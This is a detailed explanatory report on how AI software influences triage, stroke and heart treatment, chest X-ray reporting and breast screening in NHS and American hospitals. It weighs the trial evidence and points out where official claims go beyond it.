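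Ashour and colleagues also project that AI could mean 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. They calculated these figures, rather than observing them in patients, by multiplying each model's sensitivity and specificity by the share of patients who were critically ill. Where a study didn't report that share, they assumed one, typically 5–10%. The calculation doesn't account for nurses who reject correct suggestions or catch wrong ones, so it describes what would happen if staff always followed the software. The review's savings and fairness estimates are projections of the same kind. The researchers call for prospective studies in several hospitals before these tools enter routine use.

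### A&E departments and surgical waiting lists in the UK

British accident and emergency (A&E) departments also rely on nurses to sort patients. Many use the Manchester Triage System, in which the nurse follows a flowchart for the patient's main complaint and assigns one of five colour-coded levels. Like the NEWS2 score, this isn't AI, even when it runs on a computer. NHS England has offered hospitals software that forecasts emergency admissions. This software helps managers plan beds and staff but doesn't rank patients in the waiting room.

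Some departments may have added AI to this process, but there is no national count of how many. The better-known trials include no British equivalent of the Yale study, so the American results are the closest guide. They may not transfer well, because TriageGO uses models built for each site, and the Manchester system defines its levels by symptoms, while the American scale defines its lower levels by resources.

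Software can more directly influence the order of a surgical waiting list, because there is time to score everyone on it. Surgeons normally give each patient a national priority category, from operations needed within hours to those that can wait more than three months. These categories are broad, so thousands of patients in one region may share the same one. Hospitals in Cheshire and Merseyside have used a tool from the company C2-Ai that estimates each waiting patient's risk of complications and death. Staff can use these estimates to review the order within a category, and a patient who moves down the list may never learn that software played a part. The published claims of benefit come largely from the company and its NHS partners, and are much weaker evidence than a randomised trial would be.

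### The NHS App's triage tool

The largest British triage project starts before the patient reaches a hospital. In July 2026, NHS England announced an AI tool in the NHS App, which patients in England use to manage their care (*NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*). The tool asks about symptoms and adapts its questions to the answers. It then either sends the person to a service or passes the information to clinicians, who decide how urgent the case is. Destinations include a GP appointment, a pharmacy, a community service, self-care at home and A&E.

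The tool can therefore send someone to A&E before any hospital clinician has seen them. It doesn't decide how long they wait there, because a nurse will assess them on arrival like anyone else. Advice to stay at home is riskier because no nurse sees the patient, so a mistake may go unnoticed until the patient gets worse.

The evidence in the announcement comes from one GP practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients. The number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%, and patients remained as satisfied as before. That is useful for a practice with busy phone lines, but it is very little evidence that the tool is safe. The phone queue would shrink as people switched to the app, even if the tool often sent them to the wrong place. NHS England gives no figures for how often the tool chose the right service or missed an emergency.

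Those figures will matter more as the tool spreads. It is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and every user of the app by April 2028. Suppose that 200,000 people use it once each and 2,000 of them need A&E. If it recognised 95% of those emergencies, it would direct the other 100 people elsewhere. If it also sent 10% of everyone else to A&E unnecessarily, that would add 19,800 visits. These rates are invented, but Ashour and colleagues found that symptom checkers for patients generally trade more false alarms for fewer missed emergencies. A cautious tool could therefore lengthen A&E queues while reducing the number of people waiting on the phone for a GP.

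Patients can still contact their practice in the usual ways and can ignore the app's advice. A doctor at the Sussex practice says the app "hasn't replaced our judgement", which is plausible for the cases it passes to the practice's clinicians. But the announcement doesn't mention any clinician checking the decision before the app sends a patient straight to a pharmacy or tells them to rest at home.

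## Does scan software decide who gets a stroke or heart procedure?

A specialist still decides who gets a stroke or heart procedure, but scan software can change how soon that specialist hears about a patient. In the best American trial, clot removal for stroke patients began about 11 minutes sooner once staff were receiving the software's alerts. English hospitals that adopted similar software then treated more patients, though the increase was probably smaller than the headline figures. In heart care, doctors use a number computed from a scan to help choose who has an invasive test, and a newer score leads them to prescribe more drugs.

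### From a brain scan to clot removal

Most strokes happen because a clot blocks an artery to the brain. Doctors can inject a drug to dissolve the clot (thrombolysis) if they start within 4.5 hours of the first symptoms. If the clot is in a large artery, a specialist may be able to remove it by thrombectomy, pulling it out through a thin tube usually threaded up from the groin. Thrombectomy works best early, because brain tissue beyond the clot keeps dying until blood reaches it again. Every 20-minute delay cuts the chance of a full recovery by around 1%, according to NHS England's *‘Life-changing’ AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* (2025).

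Doctors use up to three kinds of scan to choose the treatment, as NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to help clinical decision making in stroke* (2024) explains:

- A plain CT scan shows whether the patient has a bleed, in which case both treatments would do harm.
- CT angiography, which uses dye to show the arteries, reveals whether there is a clot that a catheter can reach.
- CT perfusion, which tracks blood flow through the brain, helps doctors estimate how much tissue they could still save. They use it mainly for patients who were last well 6 to 24 hours earlier.

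Viz.ai, Brainomix (e-Stroke) and RapidAI sell software that analyses these scans. For the 70-year-old with a weak arm in the first section, the software might flag a blocked artery within five minutes and send an alert and the images to the stroke team's phones. A doctor would check the images and call the thrombectomy specialist. Thousands of hospitals worldwide have adopted such phone-based systems, according to Devlin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *VALIDATE*.

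### A randomised trial in Houston

Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, tested Viz.ai at four Houston-area hospitals using the stepped design described in the first section. All four hospitals set up their scanners to send images to the software early on, but staff received no alerts until their hospital's activation date. The activation order was random for three hospitals. The fourth, an academic centre, went last because its many trainees needed more time to prepare.

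The trial covered 243 patients who arrived through the emergency department and had a thrombectomy. The median time from arrival to the start of the procedure was 100 minutes before the software was activated and 88 minutes afterward. After adjusting for age, sex and severity, the researchers estimated a reduction of 11.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2). When they also allowed for a gradual trend over the months, the estimate barely changed, but the interval widened to between 0.5 and 22 minutes. The software probably saved time, but it is less clear how much.

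By NHS England's figure, saving 11 minutes raises the chance of full recovery by about half a percent, which a trial of this size could not detect. After 90 days, 42% of patients in the alert period and 32% in the earlier period were living independently, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Deaths fell from 31% to 13%, far too much for 11 minutes to explain. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues had no clear explanation, but noted that somewhat fewer patients in the alert period had a clot in the internal carotid, a major artery to the brain.

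The system affected when doctors operated, but because everyone in the trial had a thrombectomy, the results can't show whether it also affected whom they chose to treat. The researchers also left out patients transferred from other hospitals, for whom faster communication might matter more.

Other American studies found similar results but have weaker designs. *Artificial intelligence in transitional care*, a review, describes a before-and-after study of 262 patients by Field and colleagues (2023). Once the regional centre had Viz.ai, thrombectomies started 15 minutes sooner after patients arrived there, and transfers from smaller hospitals were 37 minutes faster. *The implementation of an artificial intelligence-based software for large vessel occlusion stroke* (Akhter, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a study of 222 patients, also found faster treatment after one urban hospital introduced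 the software. One of its authors was a Viz.ai employee. Hospitals constantly try to shorten these times because certification depends on them, so some of the improvement would probably have happened without the software.

### Thrombectomy rates in England

Nearly three-quarters of English stroke patients go first to a nearby hospital, which usually cannot perform a thrombectomy. A doctor there has to recognise the clot and arrange a transfer, so software could affect whether a patient gets the procedure.

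*Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England* (Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 hospitals that introduced Brainomix's software with the other 81 English hospitals that admit stroke patients. It covered two periods, January 2019 to February 2020 and January 2022 to February 2023.

| | 26 evaluation hospitals | 81 other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
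| Stroke patients who had a thrombectomy, earlier period | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Stroke patients who had a thrombectomy, later period | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| Hospitals with stroke AI by the end of the earlier period | 0 | 5 |
| Hospitals with stroke AI by the end of the later period | 26 | 56 |

(The paper prints the number of untreated patients where the totals should be, but its percentages are right.)

NHS England presents this as a comparison with "hospitals not using the technology", but most of the other hospitals had AI software by the end, which could hide some of its benefit. However, the 26 hospitals were not assigned at random, and their staff may have been unusually keen to improve stroke care. If their rate had grown in proportion to the rate elsewhere, it would have reached about 3.7%. The actual rate was higher by about 9 thrombectomies per 1,000 stroke patients, which is a worthwhile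 gain if the software caused it, but much less than a doubling.

Within the 26 hospitals, 5.9% of patients whose scans went through the software had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of the rest. But doctors sometimes had to send scans to the software by hand, and they may have done so mainly for patients they already thought they could treat.

The figures for the clot-dissolving drug suggest that this happened. Doctors gave it to 17.7% of patients whose scans the software had analysed and to 9.0% of the others. If the software had caused that difference, use of the drug should have risen once the hospitals had the software, but it fell from 15.0% to 13.2%, and the fall was similar elsewhere. The thrombectomy comparison probably has the same problem. When the researchers weighted the two groups to make them more alike, the odds of thrombectomy were 29% higher with the software, compared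 with 57% higher in their main analysis.

Selection also makes the transfer times hard to interpret. Patients transferred for thrombectomy spent a median of 128 minutes at the first hospital if the software had analysed their scans and 192 minutes if it had not. NHS England attributes the difference to the software, but doctors also move faster when a stroke is obvious. NHS England also says that around 15,000 patients "directly benefitted", but that figure includes everyone whose scan the software processed, and 912 of them had a thrombectomy.

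Outcomes differed little between the two groups. At discharge, 47.1% of patients in the software group had little or no disability, compared with 45.6% in the other group, and 10.5% of each group died in hospital. Four of the study's authors work for Brainomix and hold share options, though the company's staff did not carry out the analysis.

### Is it the detection or the phone?

Each of these products combines a clot detector with a way to share scans and messages. The Houston trial switched on the alerts, the images on staff's phones and the group messaging together, so it cannot separate their effects. Staff also knew that colleagues could now see how fast they were working, which may have made them work faster.

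There is some evidence that the software helps clinicians read scans. In *Artificial intelligence assisted detection of large vessel occlusion on CT angiography*, 21 NHS clinicians read the same 20 cases, half with the software and half without. They found blocked arteries more accurately and quickly with it, though their diagnoses did not differ significantly. Half of the cases had a blocked artery, a much higher share than a hospital would see, and the readers did not have to arrange an ambulance.

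Stakeholders and experts told NICE that rapid image sharing could be a key benefit of the software, because it lets a specialist judge a scan taken at another hospital. The English results fit that explanation, since the software was more strongly associated with thrombectomy at hospitals that had to transfer patients. But those hospitals also have fewer experts to read the scans, so better detection would produce the same pattern.

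If most of the benefit comes from communication, the software's analysis of the scan influences treatment less than the results suggest. Hospitals could in principle share images without AI, although stakeholders told NICE that upgrading the NHS's own systems to do this would be expensive.

### Missed clots and NICE's conditions

Nobody has a good figure for how often these tools cause doctors to miss a clot. NICE found 15 accuracy studies, but all of them tested the software alone, without a clinician. Studies of treatment times don't help, because they usually include only patients who were treated. If the software missed a clot and the lack of an alert reassured the doctor, the untreated patient would usually be left out of the study.

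The software also sometimes produces no result. In one study that NICE reviewed, it failed to process 20 of 176 perfusion scans (11%), for reasons such as patients moving. Clinical experts thought the rate in practice could be higher.

NICE has conditionally recommended e-Stroke, RapidAI and Viz. A health professional must review every scan, and hospitals must keep their existing reporting procedures. NICE also warns clinicians to be cautious about changing their findings because of the software. The FDA's class for triage software likewise leaves the normal reading process in place. When NICE last reviewed its guidance in May 2024, before the English evaluation appeared, it considered the software's effect on treatment uncertain. By then, 99 of England's 107 stroke units were already using the software.

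### What else decides a thrombectomy?

The thrombectomy specialist makes the final decision with the stroke team and, where possible, the patient or family. They consider how severe the stroke is, when it began, how much brain tissue has already died and how well the patient was functioning before it.

In Nagaratnam and colleagues' model of English patients, each extra point on a scale of disability before the stroke cut the odds of thrombectomy by almost half. Patients aged 90 or over had less than a quarter of the odds of the youngest patients. The odds were also 44% lower for a stroke that began on a Saturday than for one that began on a Friday, a slightly larger gap than the one between patients with and without the software. The most likely reason for the Saturday gap is that fewer specialists worked at weekends, a shortage that software alerts cannot make up for.

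### How FFR-CT steers heart patients

Software has a more direct effect on the choice of procedure in people with stable chest pain. A CT scan of the heart can show a narrowed artery, but a narrowing that looks serious may still let enough blood through. To find out, a cardiologist can pass a catheter into the heart's arteries (invasive angiography) and measure the pressure on both sides of the narrowing. The result is the fractional flow reserve, or FFR:

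FFR = pressure beyond the narrowing ÷ pressure in the aorta

The cardiologist measures the blood pressure before and after the narrowing in the artery while a drug keeps blood flow at its maximum. If the pressure is 90 millimetres of mercury before the narrowing and 72 after it, the fractional flow reserve (FFR) is 0.80, so a fifth of the pressure is lost.

FFR-CT estimates the same ratio without a catheter. The American company HeartFlow uses software to trace the arteries on the CT scan, build a three-dimensional model of them, and calculate the pressure at each point from the equations of fluid flow. *Prognostic Value of Coronary Computed Tomography Angiography–Derived Fractional Flow Reserve*, a study of English patients, classes a value above 0.80 as normal, 0.71 to 0.80 as borderline, and anything lower as reduced or severely reduced. If the value is normal, a cardiologist will usually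 treat the patient with drugs, but a patient with a low value is more likely to have invasive angiography, and then perhaps a stent to hold the artery open or a bypass operation.

A study from outside the US and UK, *Selective FFRCT testing in suspected stable angina in clinical practice*, follows patients through these steps. Doctors chose FFR-CT for 375 of 3,974 patients who had a heart CT. After the analysis, they sent 100 of them for invasive angiography and decided against it for 267. Angiography confirmed a seriously narrowed artery in 62 of the 100, and 53 had a stent or bypass. The FFR-CT result guided these decisions, but the study did not record what the doctors would have done without it.

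### Does FFR-CT prevent unnecessary procedures?

The best British evidence is the FORECAST trial, reported in *Fractional flow reserve derived from computed tomography coronary angiography*. The trial randomly assigned 1,400 patients with stable chest pain either to a CT scan first, with FFR-CT where needed, or to usual care. In the FFR-CT group, 19% of patients had invasive angiography, compared with 25% in the usual care group. Rates of serious heart problems and strokes were almost the same in both groups, and chest pain improved by a similar amount.

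That is about 42 fewer angiograms among 700 patients, 254 of whom had FFR-CT, or one avoided for every six analyses. This probably overstates the software's effect, because almost everyone in the FFR-CT group had a CT scan first, compared with 63% in usual care, and the scan alone may have reassured some doctors that an angiogram was unnecessary.

FORECAST did not show that the test saves money. Costs were £114 higher per patient in the FFR-CT group, a difference that could be due to chance. Months earlier, in an announcement published by DAIC (2021), HeartFlow had cited a NICE estimate that its test saves £391 per patient.

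FISH&CHIPS, a much larger English study, covered 90,553 patients who had a heart CT at 27 hospitals between 2017 and 2020. Fairbairn and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of a national AI technology program on cardiovascular outcomes*, compared patients scanned before and after their hospital gained access to FFR-CT. Invasive angiography fell from 16.0% to 14.9% of patients, and deaths did not differ after adjustment. The fall is smaller than in FORECAST partly because most patients in the later group never needed FFR-CT. The pandemic could account for some of the drop in angiography, since hospitals postponed many planned procedures in 2020.

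The main trial with American patients is PRECISE, which HeartFlow funded and which enrolled 2,103 people in North America and Europe. In one group, patients at very low risk had no immediate tests, and the rest had a CT scan, with FFR-CT where needed. Over a year, about 4% of this group died, had a heart attack or had an invasive angiogram that found no serious narrowing, compared with 11% of the group given the usual tests. Nearly all of the difference came from fewer such angiograms. Like FORECAST, PRECISE tested a whole strategy, so FFR-CT can account for only part of the difference.

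In the English programme, the clinical team chose which scans to send for analysis and decided what to do with the results. A cardiologist also considers how bad the chest pain is, whether drugs relieve it, which artery is narrowed and whether the patient wants a procedure. A patient with an FFR-CT of 0.78 and mild symptoms may reasonably stay on tablets, while one with 0.82 and severe pain may still need angiography.

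### A heart score that changes prescriptions

CaRi-Heart, from the British company Caristo Diagnostics, affects drug treatment more than procedures. Inflamed heart arteries alter the fat around them, and the software measures this change on an ordinary heart CT. It combines this measurement with the amount of plaque in the arteries and risk factors such as diabetes and smoking to estimate the patient's risk of dying from heart disease within eight years.

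Henry, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Coronary inflammation and AI-Risk scores from cardiovascular computed tomography*, made an unusually direct measurement of how scan software influences treatment. Cardiologists in Jersey, which is not part of the UK, recorded a treatment plan for each of 164 patients, then saw the software's results at least 48 hours later and recorded any change. They changed the plan for 54 patients (33%), in every case by starting a statin or adding to statin treatment.

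| Software's risk category | Patients | Plans changed |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | 85 | 5 (6%) |
| High | 49 | 25 (51%) |
| Very high | 30 | 24 (80%) |

The cardiologists took the score seriously, though some might have changed their minds after two days anyway. Their response was also one-sided, since they reduced nobody's treatment even though the software put 39 patients in a lower risk category than QRISK3, a standard British risk calculator.

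NHS results are similar. The technology's developers and their collaborators found that its results changed treatment for 45% of 744 patients at four NHS hospitals (Chan, Wahome and colleagues, 2024, *Inflammatory risk and cardiovascular events in patients without obstructive coronary artery disease*). Henry and colleagues report that 37% of patients started a statin or took a higher dose, and 8% received other treatments.

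A later study in Milton Keynes found an even larger effect on recommendations. *Computed Tomography Angiography-Derived Pericoronary Fat Attenuation Index and AI-Based Cardiovascular Risk Score* (Sanfeliu Garces, Alsinbili and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of recommendations for the same 133 patients. Cardiologists recommended new or stronger preventive drugs for 30% under the usual pathway and for 84% with CaRi-Heart. The drugs listed in the software's reports did not differ significantly between patients at high and lower risk, so the new pathway may simply have led to more treatment for nearly everyone. The study did not record whether patients took the drugs or benefited from them. Some recommendations were for colchicine, an anti-inflammatory drug that has no UK licence for preventing heart disease.

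The cardiologist can reject the CaRi-Heart score, and the patient can refuse the tablets. Both have reason to hesitate, because no study has yet shown that treating people based on the score prevents heart attacks or deaths. In 2023 NICE called the test's value unclear for that reason, and because nobody had defined which treatments should follow a result. In its *Review decision* (2025), NICE said that new evidence could change its recommendations and that it would update them. The company announced in July 2026 that the FDA had authorised the test, according to ConsultantLive's *CaRi-Heart receives FDA De Novo authorization for coronary inflammation* (2026). The score's ability to predict risk also has less support outside the developers' own research. The review *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* cites a study of people with suspected heart attacks or unstable angina in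 which measuring the fat around the arteries added nothing to a measure of high-risk plaque.

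## Who reads the image when AI is used for chest X-rays and breast screening?

A person still reads every image in the British programmes described here. For chest X-rays, software marks possible abnormalities and moves some images up the reading list. In the largest randomised trial, moving X-rays up the list brought reports forward by about 13 hours but had no detectable effect on when patients were diagnosed with lung cancer. Breast screening may change more. Two specialists now check each woman's images, and a trial that started in November 2026 is testing whether one specialist using software is enough for most women.

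### Three jobs for the software

Suppose a 62-year-old man has been coughing for six weeks and his GP sends him for a chest X-ray. Software can mark a shadow on his lung for whoever reads the image, and it can move his X-ray up the list so that someone reads it sooner. If the reader reports a suspected cancer, the man has a CT scan and then usually a biopsy, and doctors base his treatment on those results.

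In breast screening, software can also replace one of the two people who read each mammogram (breast X-ray). The readers decide whether to recall a woman for more images, an ultrasound scan and perhaps a needle biopsy, so software that replaces one of them affects who has those tests.

Whichever job it does, the software affects who gets further tests, and how soon, more than it affects treatment. If it misses a shadow, this can delay cancer treatment by months. It can also mark a healthy person's image by mistake, which can lead to a CT scan and a worrying wait.

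People also decide which findings count as urgent. The chest software in the trial below looks for 29 types of abnormality, and many of them, such as an enlarged heart, don't suggest cancer. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, developers have typically relied on experts to choose a few findings that move an X-ray up the queue. Some cancers stay in the ordinary queue when the list of urgent findings is short, but a long list makes so many X-rays urgent that the label is little help in deciding which to read first.

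### What English hospitals did with chest X-ray software

In 2023 NHS England put £21 million into AI for chest scans at 66 trusts. A team led from University College London evaluated the programme in two phases. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) reports the first phase, in which the researchers interviewed staff, observed meetings and read local plans in 10 regional imaging networks. Nine of the networks wanted the software to look for signs of lung cancer, and eight wanted it to put urgent cases first.

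Five networks also wanted the AI to spot misplaced tubes, including feeding tubes. Spotting one has an unusually direct link to treatment, because a feeding tube that ends in the lung can kill the patient, and staff can remove it within minutes of seeing the X-ray.

Trainers told staff to treat the software as decision support and to look at its output only after making their own assessment. Staff who disagreed with the output would then follow the trust's procedure for discrepancies. This order is sensible but hard to follow when the software has sorted the reading list, because a radiologist who opens an X-ray from the top of the list already knows that the software has flagged a possible abnormality.

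In seven networks, radiologists and radiographers would use the software's output, but one network planned to include other doctors and nurse practitioners. These additional staff may read far fewer chest X-rays, which would make it harder for them to tell when the software is wrong.

The first phase could not show how staff used the tools, because the tools arrived late. NHS England had expected trusts to start using them in December 2023. By June 2025, 23 of the 66 trusts had still not done so, according to *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* by Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues. Losing bidders disputed the contracts, trusts had different computer systems and approval procedures, and the staff who had to resolve these problems were also treating patients.

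Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), written by three of the evaluators, reports the results of the second phase, which covered actual use. Staff generally liked the software and used it for reassurance when checking their own reading. Where the team could measure this, the software had prioritised about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer. Suspected cancers were also more likely than less urgent images to have a report within 24 hours.

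The sorting appears from those figures to have worked roughly as intended, but they don't include how many X-rays showing nothing serious the software also sent to the front of the queue. Some suspicious images would have gone to the front anyway, since radiographers can flag them by hand.

The effect on patients was much less consistent. Some trusts followed up more people after introducing the software, and others followed up fewer. More follow-up could mean more cancers found or more false alarms, and less could mean fewer false alarms or more missed cancers. Many trusts lacked the data to monitor the effect, which surprised one of the evaluators, Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, more than anything else in the project.

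The evaluators found lower costs and slightly better health than just before the software was introduced, but they called the health gain negligible. Results were better in trusts without a major shortage of CT capacity, which fits what the randomised trial found.

### Faster reports without faster diagnosis

LungIMPACT tested the effect of using AI to reorder the queue of chest X-rays at five NHS trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) analysed 93,326 X-rays requested by GPs and other primary care staff in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. Qure.ai's qXR software processed all of them. It returned a copy of each image with the suspicious area outlined and the findings labelled (*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS*).

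Readers could see these marks on every day of the trial. The researchers randomised only the prioritisation, by day, so the software also flagged abnormal X-rays in the worklist for immediate reporting on some days but not others.

| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation off | Prioritisation on |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Any later CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
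| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

(The 53-day figure is longer than the wait for a diagnosis because it includes many CT scans that patients had later for unrelated reasons.)

Only the change in reporting time was statistically significant. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ significantly. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not include prioritisation when they install chest X-ray software for these patients.

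The trial can't rule out a small benefit. Only 558 patients had lung cancer, and the 95% confidence interval for time to diagnosis runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or roughly a week either way. But a gain of several weeks, which a patient would notice, is very unlikely.

Even the 13-hour difference may slightly overstate the benefit of prioritisation, because part of it may come from longer waits in the comparison group. X-rays typically waited two days, so those from different days must often have shared a reading list. A flagged X-ray from a Tuesday with prioritisation could then overtake an unflagged one from the Monday without it.

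Faster reports most likely made so little difference because patients still had to wait for everything afterwards. Under national guidance, patients should have a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. Only 477 patients in the trial had a scan within 72 hours, split almost equally between the two groups. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next", Nick Woznitza said in the announcement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial.

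An earlier trial by members of the same team supports this explanation. It changed both when X-rays were reported and what happened next, because radiographers read each X-ray immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days, but the trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Studies can make the software look better than it is when a hospital introduces it alongside a new care pathway. Woznitza and colleagues describe an English trust where the wait from X-ray to CT fell from 6 to 3.6 days after it introduced AI, but the trust had also extensively reorganised the pathway. A Scottish service reported that treatment started a week sooner, but it had also hired another radiologist and a member of staff to guide patients through the system.

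### When the reader and the software disagreed

LungIMPACT also provides the best British figures on how often readers disagree with this kind of software. The reader's report differed from the software's output on at least one finding in 28,261 X-rays, or 30%. Experienced radiologists and reporting radiographers reviewed 26,505 of these.

When the software and the readers disagreed about an X-ray, reviewers mostly found nothing that needed action, and they confirmed only about a third of the abnormalities that the software had marked. Readers told the researchers that they could dismiss most false marks quickly, so the 30% of X-rays with a disagreement didn't all take much longer to read.

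The paper's abstract reports 6,750 disagreements with an actionable finding. That seems to be a mistake, because it includes the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed. The detailed results add up to 4,994, or 19% of the X-rays reviewed. Most of these were for the patient's GP to handle, while 1,231 needed a CT scan because of a suspicious area or a nodule (a small round spot).

Those 1,231 are not all cases in which the software saw something that the reader missed. A disagreement about heart size counts even if the reader and the software both found the same tumour. The results for patients who turned out to have lung cancer are easier to interpret:

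| | Software: abnormal | Software: normal |
|---|---|---|
| **Report: abnormal** | 450 patients, diagnosed after a median of 38 days | 22 patients, 50 days |
| **Report: normal** | 53 patients, 106 days | 33 patients, 177 days |

In 53 patients, about 1 in 10 of those with cancer, the software marked the image as abnormal but the reader reported it as normal. If readers had followed the software, some of these patients might have been diagnosed two months sooner. But "abnormal" covers any abnormality, so in some cases the software may have marked something other than the tumour. Woznitza and colleagues say they know of only a few definite errors by the readers, and they plan to study these cases further.

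Readers who followed the software every time would have acted on a great many false marks to reach those 53 people. The software marked nothing for 22 patients whose reports were abnormal, and a reader who trusted that clean result would have harmed them.

These results don't show how much the marks changed the reports, because readers had them every day of the trial. Woznitza and colleagues argue that comparing AI with no AI would probably not have shown a meaningful difference in the wait for a CT scan. That is plausible given the queues for scans, but they didn't test it, and the marks could matter most for cancers that the reader would otherwise have missed.

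The disagreement rate also applies to only one product. EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models* describes a comparison of seven commercial tools on more than 5,000 chest X-rays from one British centre. The tools varied substantially in how many cancers they caught and how many false alarms they raised. If a trust switches suppliers, its readers' habits may therefore not suit the new software. One trust in the English programme had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt.

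### Did analysis fall from eight days to four?

As the second section explained, the government's June 2026 announcement compared an average of 4 days with an earlier 8 days for the most complex cases only. Later in the announcement, the minister for digital government, Ian Murray, left out this qualification and spoke of patients getting an answer "in 4 days instead of 8".

Other evidence makes a general fall from 8 days to 4 hard to believe. Woznitza and colleagues give a national median of 2 days for reporting chest X-rays requested in primary care, as of April 2025. The median in their trial was also about 2 days without prioritisation. An average can be higher than a median if a few X-rays wait for weeks, and some trusts may well have had an 8-day backlog. But with a median of 2 days, most patients can't have received their reports four days sooner.

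The UK government calls its figures "early data" and does not identify the hospitals or explain the calculation. It also describes the tools as proven technology, although NICE had found too little evidence to recommend any AI product for reading chest X-rays. The best available estimate of the time saved by prioritisation is LungIMPACT's 13 hours, which covers only the time to the report.

Faster reports can still be worth having, because patients find the wait for results stressful and a department with a long backlog could gain more than the five departments in the trial did. These benefits are more modest than the faster diagnoses that ministers have claimed for 4 million people.

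### What radiologists in Glasgow thought of the software

RADICAL tested the same product in Glasgow. Patients flagged by the software were meant to have a CT scan within 72 hours. Three groups of hospitals introduced it at two-month intervals. The same team's *Flagging urgent suspicion of lung cancer with AI CXR algorithms* examined which of the software's findings should count as an urgent suspicion of cancer.

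RADICAL covered 87,000 X-rays at nine hospitals. The University of Glasgow's page *The RADICAL Study* reports that the project created a large set of checked images and showed that the technology can work within the NHS. It gives no figure for how much sooner patients had a CT scan or a diagnosis, so RADICAL can't yet confirm or contradict LungIMPACT.

The staff interviews are more informative about how people used the output. For *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software*, Steel, Duncan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 radiologists, radiographers and administrators before the software arrived, and 14 of them again at least five months later. Staff believed that patients with suspicious X-rays were now getting CT scans within days. They may be right, since Glasgow had also changed the pathway, but staff would notice a quick scan more easily than a change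 in the average wait.

Staff found that the software marked too much. The radiologists grew confident about disagreeing with it, but some marks still changed what they did. One radiologist described X-rays of young people in which the software marked the hilum, where the airways and blood vessels enter the lung. The radiologist would have called these images normal, but because of the marks they saved them and asked a colleague to look.

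Another radiologist had seen colleagues order CT scans based on the software's report without looking at the X-ray for long enough, and put this down to a lack of confidence among people who read fewer chest X-rays. The same radiologist had also found several cancers that the software had missed. There were too few interviews to show how common any of this is, but they suggest that the software most influences the readers who are least able to check it.

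### Brain bleeds and lung clots in American hospitals

American radiology departments reorder their queues mainly for emergencies, where an hour's delay can matter. The results vary a lot, and much of the variation seems to be due to how long scans waited beforehand.

The most striking improvement comes from Geisinger, a health system in Pennsylvania. *Advanced machine learning in action* (Arbabshirani, Fornwalt and colleagues, 2018) reports on software applied there to 347 head CT scans that doctors had ordered as routine. The software moved 94 of them to the urgent list, and radiologists found bleeding in 60 of those. The median time to a reading was 19 minutes for the upgraded scans, compared with 512 minutes for routine ones. One outpatient with vague symptoms, who was taking a blood thinner, had a bleed, so doctors reversed the drug. Moving that scan up the queue very probably changed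 the patient's treatment.

Emergency department scans are already near the front of the reading queue, so software can save less time by moving them up. *Radiologist Worklist Reprioritization Using Artificial Intelligence* (Batra et al., 2023) compared reporting times at a Texas medical centre before and after software began prioritising CT scans with suspected lung clots. For patients who did have a clot, the average reporting time fell from about 60 minutes to 48. Saving twelve minutes could help a patient close to collapse, but many patients with a suspected clot start a blood thinner before the scan.

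*Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage on Noncontrast Head CT Examinations* (Savage et al., 2024) found no benefit from the software. At the hospital studied, reports on scans that showed bleeding took about two and a half hours with or without it. Radiologists were already finding nearly all the bleeds, and they were no more accurate with the software.

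These studies measured reporting times and accuracy, and were not designed to show whether more patients survived. LungIMPACT is a reason to be cautious about assuming that more did. But a neurosurgeon can act on a brain bleed much faster than the NHS can arrange a lung biopsy, so minutes saved in reporting a brain scan are more likely to lead to earlier treatment.

### Two readers in Britain and one in America

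The NHS invites women for breast screening every three years from the age of 50 until they are 71. Two specialists read each woman's mammograms. If they agree, she is recalled or gets the all-clear. If they disagree, a third specialist or a small group decides, a step the NHS calls arbitration.

The value of a second reader depends on the two readers making different mistakes. Suppose 90 of 10,000 women have a cancer that shows on the mammogram, and each reader catches 80% of them. The first reader finds 72. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second reader finds about 14 of the remaining 18. In practice the gain is smaller, because both readers tend to miss the same faint cancers.

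In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each screening mammogram. American radiologists recall about 1 woman in 10, compared with about 1 in 25 in Britain. Britain's use of two readers explains only part of the difference, as American doctors also have more reason to fear a lawsuit over a missed cancer.

The same software therefore adds a check in American clinics, where one person reads each mammogram, while its main attraction in Britain is that it could replace one of two readers. An American hospital that used it to save as much of its radiologists' time as British hospitals could would leave some mammograms without a human reader.

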